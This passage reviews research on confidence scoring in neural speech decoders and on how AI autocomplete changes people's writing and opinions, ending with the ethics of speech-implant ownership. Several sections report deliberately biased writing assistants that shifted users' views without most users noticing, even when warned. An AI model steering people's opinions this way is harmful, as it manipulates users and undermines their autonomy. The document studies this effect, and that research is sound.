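A decoder's confidence scores can help find its errors only if wrong outputs score lower than right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A decoder that gives every output 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong outputs. If wrong outputs do score lower, the decoder can abstain, or output nothing, when its confidence is too low.

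*Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (Kim, Ko and Lee, 2025) tested letting a decoder decline to answer when it was uncertain. Healthy adults rested or said one of 12 words and phrases aloud, such as "water", "pain" and "help me". The decoder, which averaged the probabilities from 32 small neural networks, was right 70.9% of the time when it answered every trial and 87% when it answered only the half it was most confident about. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 2.6%, compared with 6.8% for EEGNet, a widely used single network.

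The decoder answered at similar rates for all the words, so it didn't improve its accuracy by refusing a few difficult ones. But the test can't show whether abstention would block unusual messages more often than ordinary ones, because every word came up equally often and there was no language model.

### How a prior can make an error look certain

Zhang and Liu studied decoder confidence using two datasets of MEG recordings, one of 27 people listening to English speech and the other of 96 people listening to Dutch speech. For each three-second recording, the decoder tried to pick the matching audio clip from a fixed list of 1,464 English or 825 Dutch clips. It added a weighted prior score to the evidence score, as in the earlier fusion formula.

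Their main prior used brain activity from earlier in the same sentence, rather than a language model, to estimate which sentence the person was hearing, then raised the scores of clips from up to four likely sentences. This increased accuracy from 44.4% to 58.8% in English and from 21.7% to 30.0% in Dutch.

Zhang and Liu used the final margin, the gap between the two highest fused scores, as their measure of confidence. They evaluated it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones. The overall AUROC for English was 0.87.

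They then looked only at the recordings that the evidence alone got wrong, and measured how well confidence separated the errors that were repaired from those that remained. The result depended on where the right clip ranked on the evidence alone.

| Right clip's rank from evidence alone | AUROC of final margin | AUROC of prior's own margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4–5 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
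| 6–10 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 11–20 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 21–50 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

When the right clip started second or third, outputs with wide final margins were more likely to be correct. The prior had corrected 84% of the quarter with the widest margins, but only 42% of the quarter with the narrowest. The pattern reversed when the right clip started between 21st and 50th, where the prior had corrected 0.55% of the widest-margin quarter and 1.37% of the narrowest. The Dutch recordings showed the same reversal, although there were few corrections at the lowest ranks.

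When the right candidate started below 20th place, the prior corrected only 179 of 41,508 cases across three separately trained decoders. Nearly half of the remaining English errors started this way. A system should therefore treat almost every output in this group as unreliable, whatever its margin. In real use, however, the system can't identify these outputs, because finding the right candidate's rank requires knowing the right answer.

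### Why a repair wins narrowly

Suppose the woman's decoder uses a fusion weight of 1 and considers three destinations. Here are invented scores for two attempts, one where she means "lake" and one where she means "wake".

| Destination | Prior | Evidence, "lake" meant | Total | Evidence, "wake" meant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| bank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| wake | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

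When she means "lake", the evidence favors "wake" by 3 points and the prior favors "lake" by 4, so the decoder correctly chooses "lake" by a margin of 1 point.

When she means "wake", the evidence scores "lake" 1 point above "bank", and the prior widens that lead to 4. Both words are wrong, and "wake" scores too low to affect the margin. If the system asks her to confirm any output with a margin below 2, it will ask about the correct sentence but speak the wrong one without checking.

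Zhang and Liu express the limit on a repair as follows:

final margin of a repair ≤ fusion weight × range of prior scores − initial deficit

The initial deficit is how far the right candidate trails the leader on evidence alone. A residual error doesn't have this deficit to close, so its margin can grow freely. In one real case, the prior raised the right clip from 40th to 7th place, but the wrong winner's margin grew from 0.07 to 3.54. Among residual errors that started at ranks 21–50, the right clip finished second only 2% of the time, so the margin was nearly always between two wrong answers.

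The formula implies that repairs will win by wider margins at a higher fusion weight. Zhang and Liu tested this by changing only the weight. At 0.5, wide margins were associated with wrong output in both rank groups that had enough repairs to measure. At 4, they were associated with correct output, even when the right clip had started as low as 20th. Raising the weight also increased the number of regressions, so it isn't a simple solution.

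The formula was enough to prove 16 of the 21 reversals found with the main prior, but only 1 of the 29 found with a language model that received the true preceding words. A language model's scores cover such a wide range that the formula's limit is often too loose to be informative.

Recalibration can't solve the problem either. It can lower the confidence assigned to a margin of 4 from 95% to 70%, but an output with a margin of 4 will still rank above one with a margin of 1.

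### Keeping the two scores separate

Zhang and Liu propose keeping the evidence and prior scores instead of judging confidence only from their sum. The prior's margin, which is the gap between its two highest-scoring options before fusion, separated repairs from residual errors well at every rank (last column of the AUROC table). When this gap was in the widest fifth, the prior's top-scoring sentence was correct 98% of the time, compared with 20% in the narrowest fifth.

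They also trained small neural networks to estimate whether the right clip was among the top 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. The system then gave the shortest list that was likely enough to contain it, or abstained. They compared different inputs to these networks while keeping the share of lists that contained the right clip at about 92%.

| Information used to estimate confidence | Recordings answered | Average list length |
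|---|---|---|
| Final margin | 56.7% | 6.3 |
| Six measures of the fused scores | 66.6% | 5.8 |
| Fused and evidence scores | 72.5% | 5.2 |
| Fused, evidence and prior scores | 74.5% | 5.2 |

Using all the information let the system answer more often and with shorter lists. But more than half of the improvement, 9.9 of 17.8 percentage points, came from describing the fused scores in more detail. The other 7.9 points came from adding the separate evidence and prior scores.

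The 92% figure is also an average. When the right clip ranked between 21st and 50th on the evidence, the full system gave a list 38% of the time, and only about half of those lists contained the right clip. When the right clip ranked below 50th, the system gave a list 31% of the time, and only 7% of those lists contained it. If the woman's request for the wake fell into the last group, the system would usually abstain, and any list it gave her would probably leave out the wake.

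A conversation usually needs one answer. When Zhang and Liu allowed only one, the full system responded to 58.3% of recordings and was right on 90.5% of those.

These percentages may not apply to a working speech implant. The researchers analysed existing recordings of people listening, not trying to speak. The decoder chose from a fixed list that always included the right answer, and it was given the start time of each word and sentence. An implant must generate its own candidates, and one wrong word can distort its predictions about the next. The limit on a repair's margin still applies wherever a system adds a prior score to an evidence score.

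Speech recognition researchers had already found that a language model can improve accuracy but make confidence less reliable. In Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, adding a language model cut the word error rate on clear recordings from 7.5% to 6.8%, but a measure of confidence quality fell from 0.27 to 0.10. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every word the average accuracy as its confidence score. Adding a small network that used the language model's probability for each word fragment and information from inside the recogniser raised the measure to 0.34.

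*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) instead estimates confidence from the scores and ranks of competing candidates. Its calibration error for words was 0.35%, compared with 1.67% for the recogniser's own probabilities. In the worst confidence group, confidence and accuracy still differed by 8.2 percentage points.

### Can confidence reveal a regression?

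A user worried about overwriting needs to know when the prior has replaced a right answer. Zhang and Liu counted these regressions for several priors on 71,736 English test recordings. Decoding from the evidence alone gave the right answer for about 31,900 of them.

| Prior | Repairs | Regressions | AUROC for detecting regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier brain activity | 10,381 | 51 | 0.78 |
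| Language model with true preceding words | 10,575 | 2,542 | 0.55 |
| Language model with decoder's guesses | 2,121 | 1,223 | 0.53 |

The last column shows how well the prior's margin separated correct answers that survived fusion from the ones the prior overturned. When the prior was a language model, the margin did barely better than chance. The main remedy therefore works best with a prior that causes few regressions, and much less well with the kind of prior that most speech implants use.

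The realistic language model, which relied on the decoder's guesses about earlier words, introduced nearly six errors for every ten it corrected. Its final margins were also misleading, because residual errors tended to have wider margins than repairs, even when the right clip had started second or third (AUROC 0.29).

Using earlier brain activity as the prior probably caused fewer regressions because it came from the same person hearing the same sentence, whereas a language model reflects what people generally say. The test also favored that prior because the clips came from only 123 known sentences. But a regression could still look convincing. In one example, the right clip led by 0.04 before fusion, and a wrong clip led by 2.41 afterward.

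High confidence in the final output doesn't mean the prior improved it, because the evidence alone may already have given the right answer. Zhang and Liu define the expected benefit of a prior's change as the probability that it corrects an error minus the probability that it introduces one. If the evidence favours "wake" and the prior would change it to "lake", a negative expected benefit would be a reason to keep "wake". Their networks estimated only whether the final output was right, and Zhang and Liu leave estimating this benefit to future work.

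### Overconfidence before the language model

The neural network that reads the brain signal can also be overconfident. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Huang, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026) found that widely used brain-to-text networks remain highly confident even when they are wrong, and attributes this to a training method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

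CTC is useful because researchers don't know exactly when a paralysed person attempts each sound. Khajehnejad and colleagues explain that CTC adds up the probabilities of every possible timing that gives the right sequence. The network can therefore succeed by identifying each sound in a short burst and outputting "blank" the rest of the time. According to a conference poster, *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025), these bursts often last only one step of 40 or 80 milliseconds, much shorter than the attempted movement. Huang and colleagues conclude that CTC relies on overconfident predictions to determine the timing.

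A language model needs the network's probabilities for the alternatives, not just its first choice. Suppose the woman attempts "wake" but the network ranks "lake" first, and a language model given the news of her friend's death puts the odds at 10 to 1 for "wake". If the network's odds for "lake" are 99 to 1, "lake" still wins when the two are combined. If they are only 3 to 2, "wake" wins by nearly 7 to 1.

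Huang's team tested this idea in an earlier workshop paper, *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025). They altered the network's probabilities without changing its top answer, and found that better calibration could substantially improve the result after they added a language model. These "oracle" changes relied on knowing the right answers, so they show the possible benefit but not how to achieve it. The 2026 preprint proposes a method that first estimates when each sound occurred and then trains the network to classify the sounds. This made the probabilities more reliable without reducing accuracy.

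Better calibration won't necessarily protect unusual words. Suppose the person meant "wake", but the prior favours "lake" by 50 to 1. At a fusion weight of 1, a network that overconfidently favours "wake" by 99 to 1 overcomes the prior. If calibration reduces the network's odds to a more accurate 4 to 1, "lake" wins. Researchers should therefore check the effect of calibration on rare words separately. The conference poster reports that words with a probability below 10% in their sentence already had three times the error rate of frequent words.

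### Do warnings help people find errors?

Even a fairly good confidence score can produce poor warnings. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Amazon's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as Zhang and Liu's overall figure. Yet even with the best threshold for each transcript, they flagged only 56% of the errors, and 48% of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly. False alarms are common partly because most words are transcribed correctly.

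The researchers then asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while listening to the audio once. Participants reduced the word error rate by an average of 47% without highlighting and 48% when the system underlined doubtful words. When it underlined more words to catch more errors, the reduction was 45%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

An older experiment suggests why warnings may not help overall. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 people dictate short paragraphs and click on the errors. Underlining doubtful words increased the share of low-confidence errors that people found from 81% to 92%. For high-confidence errors, which had no visible underline, the share fell from 82% to 71%. The fall was not statistically significant, but it may mean that people stopped checking words that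 weren't underlined. If so, flagging uncertain words could make high-confidence errors, such as "lake", harder to catch.

A system can instead ask the user to confirm a sentence before speaking it. Yang and colleagues note that this can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a conversation. AI assistants face a similar trade-off when they ask clarifying questions. The woman might reasonably choose to confirm every request for someone to fetch the car, however confident the decoder is, but let the decoder say "hello" without asking.

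## Do text suggestions change what people write and think?

Text suggestions can change both what people write and what they think. In experiments, people whose keyboard or writing program favoured certain words, or one side of an argument, tended to use those words more or argue more for that side. When researchers biased the suggestions towards one side of a public debate, writers' opinions also moved that way. Researchers biased these programs on purpose, so the results don't show how much everyday suggestions affect people.

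A writer can refuse every suggestion, and any she accepts matches what she wanted at that moment, so researchers can't count decoding errors and have to compare groups instead. Comparing people who write with and without suggestions shows the total effect of the suggestions. Comparing people who see differently biased suggestions shows whether the content matters, but not what either group would have written alone. Both methods measure averages, so neither can show whether a particular writer would have chosen other words.

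### Kinder reviews and plainer captions

The first experiments used keyboards that predicted a word or short phrase. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones. The keyboard offered phrases that leaned positive for two reviews and negative for the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. That difference was about three quarters of the effect of one more star in the writer's rating of the restaurant.

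The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. They came from a model trained on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, which should have removed the bias towards praise in online reviews but didn't. At the start of a sentence, raters judged the model's phrase more positive than the reviewer's real words in 164 of 263 cases. A keyboard's suggestions can therefore be biased without anyone intending it, though the researchers found no clear bias when the same model suggested single words.

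That experiment had no group without suggestions. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) added that comparison. The researchers had 109 people each caption 12 photographs, using three keyboards. One always showed three predicted words, one never did, and one showed them only when the model's confidence was high. The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have listed it before the writer typed its first letter. They could apply this test even to captions written without suggestions.

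| Suggestions shown | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.62 | 7.93 | 6.69 |
| Always | 13.86 | 8.31 | 5.55 |
| Only when confident | 13.36 | 7.53 | 5.83 |

With suggestions always on, captions had about one fewer unpredictable word (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). The model was trained on other people's captions and had no access to the photograph being described, so it had no evidence of what made that photograph different from others.

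Arnold and colleagues suggest two ways that suggestions could change what people write. A writer about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the screen, tap it and leave out the colour, or a writer who would have typed "hitter" might tap "man" instead. An exploratory count found fewer colour words in captions written with suggestions, which fits the first example. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because then the captions would have been shortest on the keyboard that made people type every letter.

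Suggestions also helped people leave fewer typing errors and generally type faster, although the fastest typists gained less. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, people chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one without any 20 times, so they evidently did not feel that suggestions were making their writing less detailed.

### Stereotypes and local detail

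Later experiments used large language models, which can also steer what happens in a story. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people each write seven very short stories on their phones. Each story had a fixed opening, such as a visit to a doctor or a new president's first 100 days. For 340 of the participants, the keyboard suggested up to three next words from Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The researchers told the model either to follow a stereotype, for example by making the doctor a man, or to go against it. The other 74 participants got no suggestions.

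The table shows how many characters matched the gender stereotype for every one that went against it. In the wedding stories, the stereotype was a partner of the opposite sex.

| Story | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Suggestions against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Joe's wedding | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
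| Sherry's wedding | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions against the stereotype had a statistically significant effect in every story except Joe's wedding, but stereotyped characters remained more common in all five stories. Writers often overrode the suggestions. In the detective story, for example, they were less likely to accept a word if it would make the character a woman. About 26% of detectives in the United States are women, but Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested a woman 26% of the time, only 18% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26%, it would have to suggest a woman about 52% of the time.

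People therefore have priors of their own, and suggestions that contradict them have limited effect. The effect of suggestions that match most people's priors is harder to determine. Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. In a group of 74, a ratio of 14.7 to 1 means that 44 people wrote about a male president and 3 about a female one. Stories about a female president are the unusual ones that a strong prior puts at risk, but if stereotyped suggestions had changed the minds of two in every three people who would have written one, an experiment of this size would probably have missed it.

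Some writers may not have thought about the doctor's sex until the keyboard offered "he" or "she", in which case they had no intention for the suggestion to replace. Many intentions are incomplete in this way when a person starts to write, which is another reason it is hard to say what a suggestion has overwritten.

Suggestions can also make writing less specific to a culture. Baumler and Daumé describe work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that writing with an AI system pushed people towards Western norms. Indian participants described Indian festivals and foods in more generic terms, or in the exotic terms an outsider might use. This loss of detail resembles the missing colours in the photo captions, but it affects some writers more than others. Someone describing a local festival may lose the details that made it worth describing, while writers whose habits already match the model's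 training text lose little.

### No measurable difference in Google Docs

In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues tested a commercial product that nobody had biased for the experiment. Smart Compose offers to finish words, phrases and sentences in Google Docs. The researchers recruited 119 people at an American university to write for 25 minutes on a laptop about whether luck or hard work matters more for success. They collected 114 usable essays, 55 written with Smart Compose and 59 without.

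Essays written with Smart Compose were nearly indistinguishable from those written without it. They averaged 586 words, compared with 596, and sentences averaged 21 words in both groups. The researchers found no significant differences in vocabulary range, sentence complexity, reading ease or how well the text held together, even though people used many of the suggestions. On average, they saw 68, accepted 32 as offered and edited another 14.

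This is good evidence that Smart Compose doesn't drastically change the form of an essay. People spent only 12 seconds of the 25 minutes, on average, dealing with its suggestions, so it had less opportunity to influence them than a program that proposes whole arguments would.

But Cummings and colleagues did not measure content. They didn't compare how many people in each group argued for luck, which examples they chose or how predictable their words were. Measures of length and sentence structure would give "Take me to the lake" and "Take me to the wake" the same scores, and an essay could likewise switch from arguing for luck to arguing for hard work without its scores changing.

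The study was also too small to rule out modest effects on length. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 83 words fewer to 64 words more with Smart Compose. Captions in the earlier experiment were about 5% shorter when suggestions were always on. The same reduction in an essay of this length would be about 30 words, which falls within the interval, so the two results are compatible. The caption experiment could detect a smaller effect because each person used all three keyboards, so differences between writers mattered less.

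### When the writer's opinion moves

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether text suggestions change people's opinions as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's older GPT-3 model, that was secretly set up to argue for one side. Whenever the writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word.

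A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish a paid task. The effect was largest, at 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), among those who wrote for less than 160 seconds. But it was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, ample time for the five sentences required. People also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

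Participants then answered a survey without the assistant's help. Among those who had written alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 the other way. Both shifts were less than half the effect on the essays, which was about 0.5 standard deviations. Much of the assistant's influence on the essays therefore did not carry over into people's stated opinions.

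One weakness was that nobody had recorded participants' opinions beforehand. A larger project by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, addressed this. Dolan (2026) describes the project's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Something about reading the arguments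 while writing seems to have made them more influential.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. According to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two. Dolan reports that people with biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's, while those without suggestions did not. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups measured only at the end, because the researchers followed the same people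 over time.

### Refusing the suggestions

About 30% of the people who received suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This matters because people's main protection with suggestions, which they lack with a decoder, is the right to refuse.

The people who refused every suggestion were not a random sample, so comparing them with people who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing the full groups. But the bias probably makes the shift look smaller. In the earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused everything probably started further from the model's view than average, yet still ended up closer to it than people who wrote alone.

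Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why the suggestions changed people's opinions, and listed three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily when someone asks for an opinion. The third explanation could apply even to people who rejected a suggestion, as long as they read it. The first two could also apply to them if they made a similar argument in their own words.

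The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift might fade within days or build up in someone who uses the same assistant regularly. They also don't show what happens with an assistant that nobody has deliberately biased. The restaurant phrases leaned positive by accident, but they produced no significant change in the star ratings people gave after writing.

Longer suggestions may have more influence. Baumler and Daumé cite work by Dhillon and colleagues, who found that an AI system affected the opinions people expressed more strongly when it proposed whole paragraphs. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the 2026 project, says in the press release that Gmail will now suggest entire emails.

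### What writers noticed, and whether warnings helped

Most people didn't notice the bias. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only 10% of writers said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called it balanced. Only about 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument. In the 2026 project, three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

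People also tended to like biased suggestions. In the restaurant experiment, they made more favourable comments about the positive phrases than the negative ones, although one person said the predictions seemed to be "guiding my writing". User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a suggestion system changes people's messages.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and informed others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

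This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. One difference may be that people warned about misinformation can look for false claims and reject them, whereas the suggestions here were mostly arguments. In an example from Science News Explores, the model completed "In my view" with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. A reader who knows the model is biased may still find this argument reasonable, and has no obvious way to tell how much to discount it. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear beside each suggestion, but the team had not yet tested this.

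### Whose text is it?

Writers who don't notice an influence on their opinions might still know which words are theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied this by asking 30 people to imagine visiting New York and produce four postcards to a friend. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-generated one, chose one of three that the AI had generated, and received one they could not change. They then posted all four on a website and filled in the author's name.

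When asked whom each text should belong to, participants leaned towards themselves for the card they had written and towards the AI for the others. Editing a card did not give them a significantly greater sense of ownership than receiving one. Across the experiment, however, people who felt more in control of the content also felt more ownership.

The names they entered told a different story.

| How the participant got the card | Cards that named the AI as an author |
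|---|---|
| Wrote it | 0 of 30 |
| Edited it | 7 of 30 |
| Chose it from three | 6 of 30 |
| Received it | 7 of 30 |

People don't feel they own text an AI writes for them, but they don't publicly credit the AI either. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Half of their participants had a model trained on their own writing, and the other half only thought they did. This had no detectable effect on whom they felt the text belonged to, though with 15 people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

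Their reasons were mostly practical. One called the AI just a tool for saying what the writer wants to say. Another thought friends would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't bothered to write. Seventeen of the 30 opposed requiring people to label AI-assisted text, and 13 supported it.

A second study, with 96 people, found the same mismatch and compared the AI with a supposed human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to feel that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought it was human, and there was a wider gap between who they felt owned the text and whose name they published it under. So the habit of leaving out a helper's name predates AI, which has only made such help easier to get.

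The postcards are an extreme case because nobody had visited New York for the experiment, so the text had no real experiences to misrepresent. They still show that a signature is weak evidence of where the words came from, since people can sign a message without feeling that it is theirs. The opinion experiments point to a different problem, in which people feel that an argument is their own but would not have made it without the suggestions.

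### Why later approval is weak evidence

Suppose the town council asks residents whether to allow motorboats on the lake. The woman is mildly against it because of the noise. As she types her reply, her program keeps suggesting sentences about tourism and jobs. She uses one, writes two similar ones herself, and sends a letter in favour. The next day her nephew asks whether the letter reflects her view, and she says yes.

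Her answer rules out the possibility that she tapped the sentence out of tiredness and still opposed the boats, since she could have told him so. But it doesn't show whether she considered the point about jobs and found it convincing, as she might have if a neighbour had raised it, or whether her view drifted because one side's arguments kept appearing while she was trying to think. She would approve of the letter in either case. If a decoder turns "wake" into "lake", she can object because she still wants to go to the wake, but she no longer has a reason to object once a suggestion has changed what she wants.

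In Jakesch and colleagues' randomised experiment, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. If those percentages are accurate, at least 10 of every 45 people who gave that answer with the assistant would have answered differently without it. All 45 might sincerely stand by what they said, and their answers don't show which of them the assistant influenced.

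Asking people what they used to think doesn't solve the problem. Jakesch and colleagues did this at the end of their experiment and found that the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently remembered their earlier opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been.

A record made before the suggestions appear is more reliable, which is why the second 2026 experiment collected opinions weeks in advance. A single writer could just jot down a few lines of notes. Naaman told Science News Explores that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. Writing notes first might also protect the opinion itself, because stating a view can commit people to it. Jakesch's team chose not to ask for opinions beforehand for that reason, but the same commitment could help someone who wants to resist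 a biased assistant. None of these experiments tested whether writing notes first has this effect.

Notes would show the woman that she had opposed the boats on Monday and supported them on Tuesday. But she couldn't tell from them whether the suggestions caused the change, because people also change their minds when they write alone. Finding out would require a comparison with writers who had no suggestions. She also couldn't tell from the notes which view to treat as hers, because that depends on what it means to own one's words.

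## When should a system depart from what the person put in?

A system can reasonably depart from a person's input when it knows enough about her to correct more mistakes than it introduces and she can still overrule it. Some philosophers require more when the output is speech, because people often care about their words as well as the result.

### The dispute over speech implants

Maslen and Rainey (2020) argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that developers of speech BCIs should give up some speed to give users more control. Their argument has four main premises.

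1. Every part of a device can work as designed and the output can still differ from what the user meant, because a language model fills gaps and corrects improbable words.
2. People often begin to speak with only a "hazy" intention. They know that they want to agree or complain, but they choose the words as they go, so there is no finished sentence to check the output against.
3. People speak largely to express themselves, so how they say something matters to them as well as what it achieves.
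4. The more a language model contributes, the less the user shapes her own speech.

Sankaran and colleagues define agency as the ability to author and send messages that carry out one's intentions. They reply that critics should judge language models against what decoders can do without them. Unaided decoding is inaccurate, and a language model brings the output closer to what the user intended. As long as the model does this, they argue, protecting a user's agency doesn't necessarily mean limiting the model. They accept that speed and control can conflict when a language model predicts text ahead of the user to save time.

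The implant studies support this reply on average, and a person whose device gets most words wrong has little control over what she says. But when the message is unusual, such as "Take me to the wake", the language model may take away her control.

The second premise has limits too. Harrell kept looking for the exact word, which suggests that he often knew precisely what he wanted to say. Hazy intentions are probably more common in relaxed conversation.

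When an intention is hazy, accuracy can't determine whether the user owns the output, so Maslen and Rainey define ownership of speech by endorsement. A user owns an output if, on reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, she would endorse it as fitting her character or could give other reasons for standing by it. By this test, she may not own an output that accurately voices an intrusive thought, even word for word. She can own a sentence that the language model mostly predicted, much as someone might tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth".

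This definition brings the two sides closer because it lets a language model's words count as the user's own. Its weakness is that the device can also influence what she endorses. People who wrote with biased suggestions moved towards the model's opinion even after being warned about its influence. Maslen and Rainey see part of this danger, noting that hearing oneself say something can change one's view of what one meant. In a 2024 review, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues imagine a user responding to output that is nearly right with "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!"

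Ownership also differs from responsibility. In Maslen and Rainey's view, a user who knows that her device sometimes makes mistakes may be to blame for letting it produce a hurtful sentence, but not for what the sentence says. Someone who sends text written by a chatbot has less of an excuse, because he can read it first. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Brad Smith, who has ALS and controls a computer cursor with a Neuralink implant, had used the chatbot Grok to draft some of his replies. He accepted responsibility for their content. Grok suggested those sentences and Smith approved them; the implant did not decode them from his brain. His readers couldn't tell how much of the wording was his.

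### A routine request, an apology and a joke

Suppose the woman tries to say "Could you turn the heating up a bit?" and her loudspeaker plays "Please turn the heating up". She will still get the warmer room she wanted. Sankaran and colleagues' reply is convincing here, and Maslen and Rainey say similarly that a wheelchair user may not mind which path the chair takes across a room. The result still has to be right, though, even for a routine request such as "Take me to the wake".

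An apology is a harder case. She tries to tell her nephew "I'm sorry I lied", and the decoder produces the more common "I'm sorry I'm late". The result is still a fluent apology, but she has not admitted the lie, and he may think she is avoiding it.

Now suppose the decoder gets "I'm sorry" right and the screen offers "I'm sorry for any hurt I may have caused". She likes it better than her own wording and sends it. The sentence is hers by Maslen and Rainey's test. But part of the point of an apology is to name what one did, and the suggestion has made it easier for her not to. Her nephew might also value the apology less if he knew how little of it she had written, and her endorsement of the sentence doesn't account for what he thinks he is getting.

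When someone tells a joke, controlling the words can conflict with controlling the timing. People who use communication aids typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for ordinary speech, so the conversation has often moved on before they finish. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Serious?*, built four programs that listen to a conversation and use a language model to suggest jokes. One wrote a joke without guidance. The others let the user steer the joke by choosing keywords, associations or parts of the transcript.

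Five people who use communication aids tried the programs in staged conversations. The program that let them pick parts of the transcript best matched what they meant, but none rated it helpful for making jokes. Four tried the automatic one, and two rated it helpful. The researchers conclude that users will give up control for speed when timing is critical.

The participants' behaviour supports this only weakly. With the automatic program, one woman sent two suggestions unedited, including a joke about pineapple on pizza in answer to a question about her own tastes. Another participant asked for new jokes at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. A third ignored the suggestions, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered them. The woman who sent the pineapple joke said the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it", which doesn't easily fit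 either side's account.

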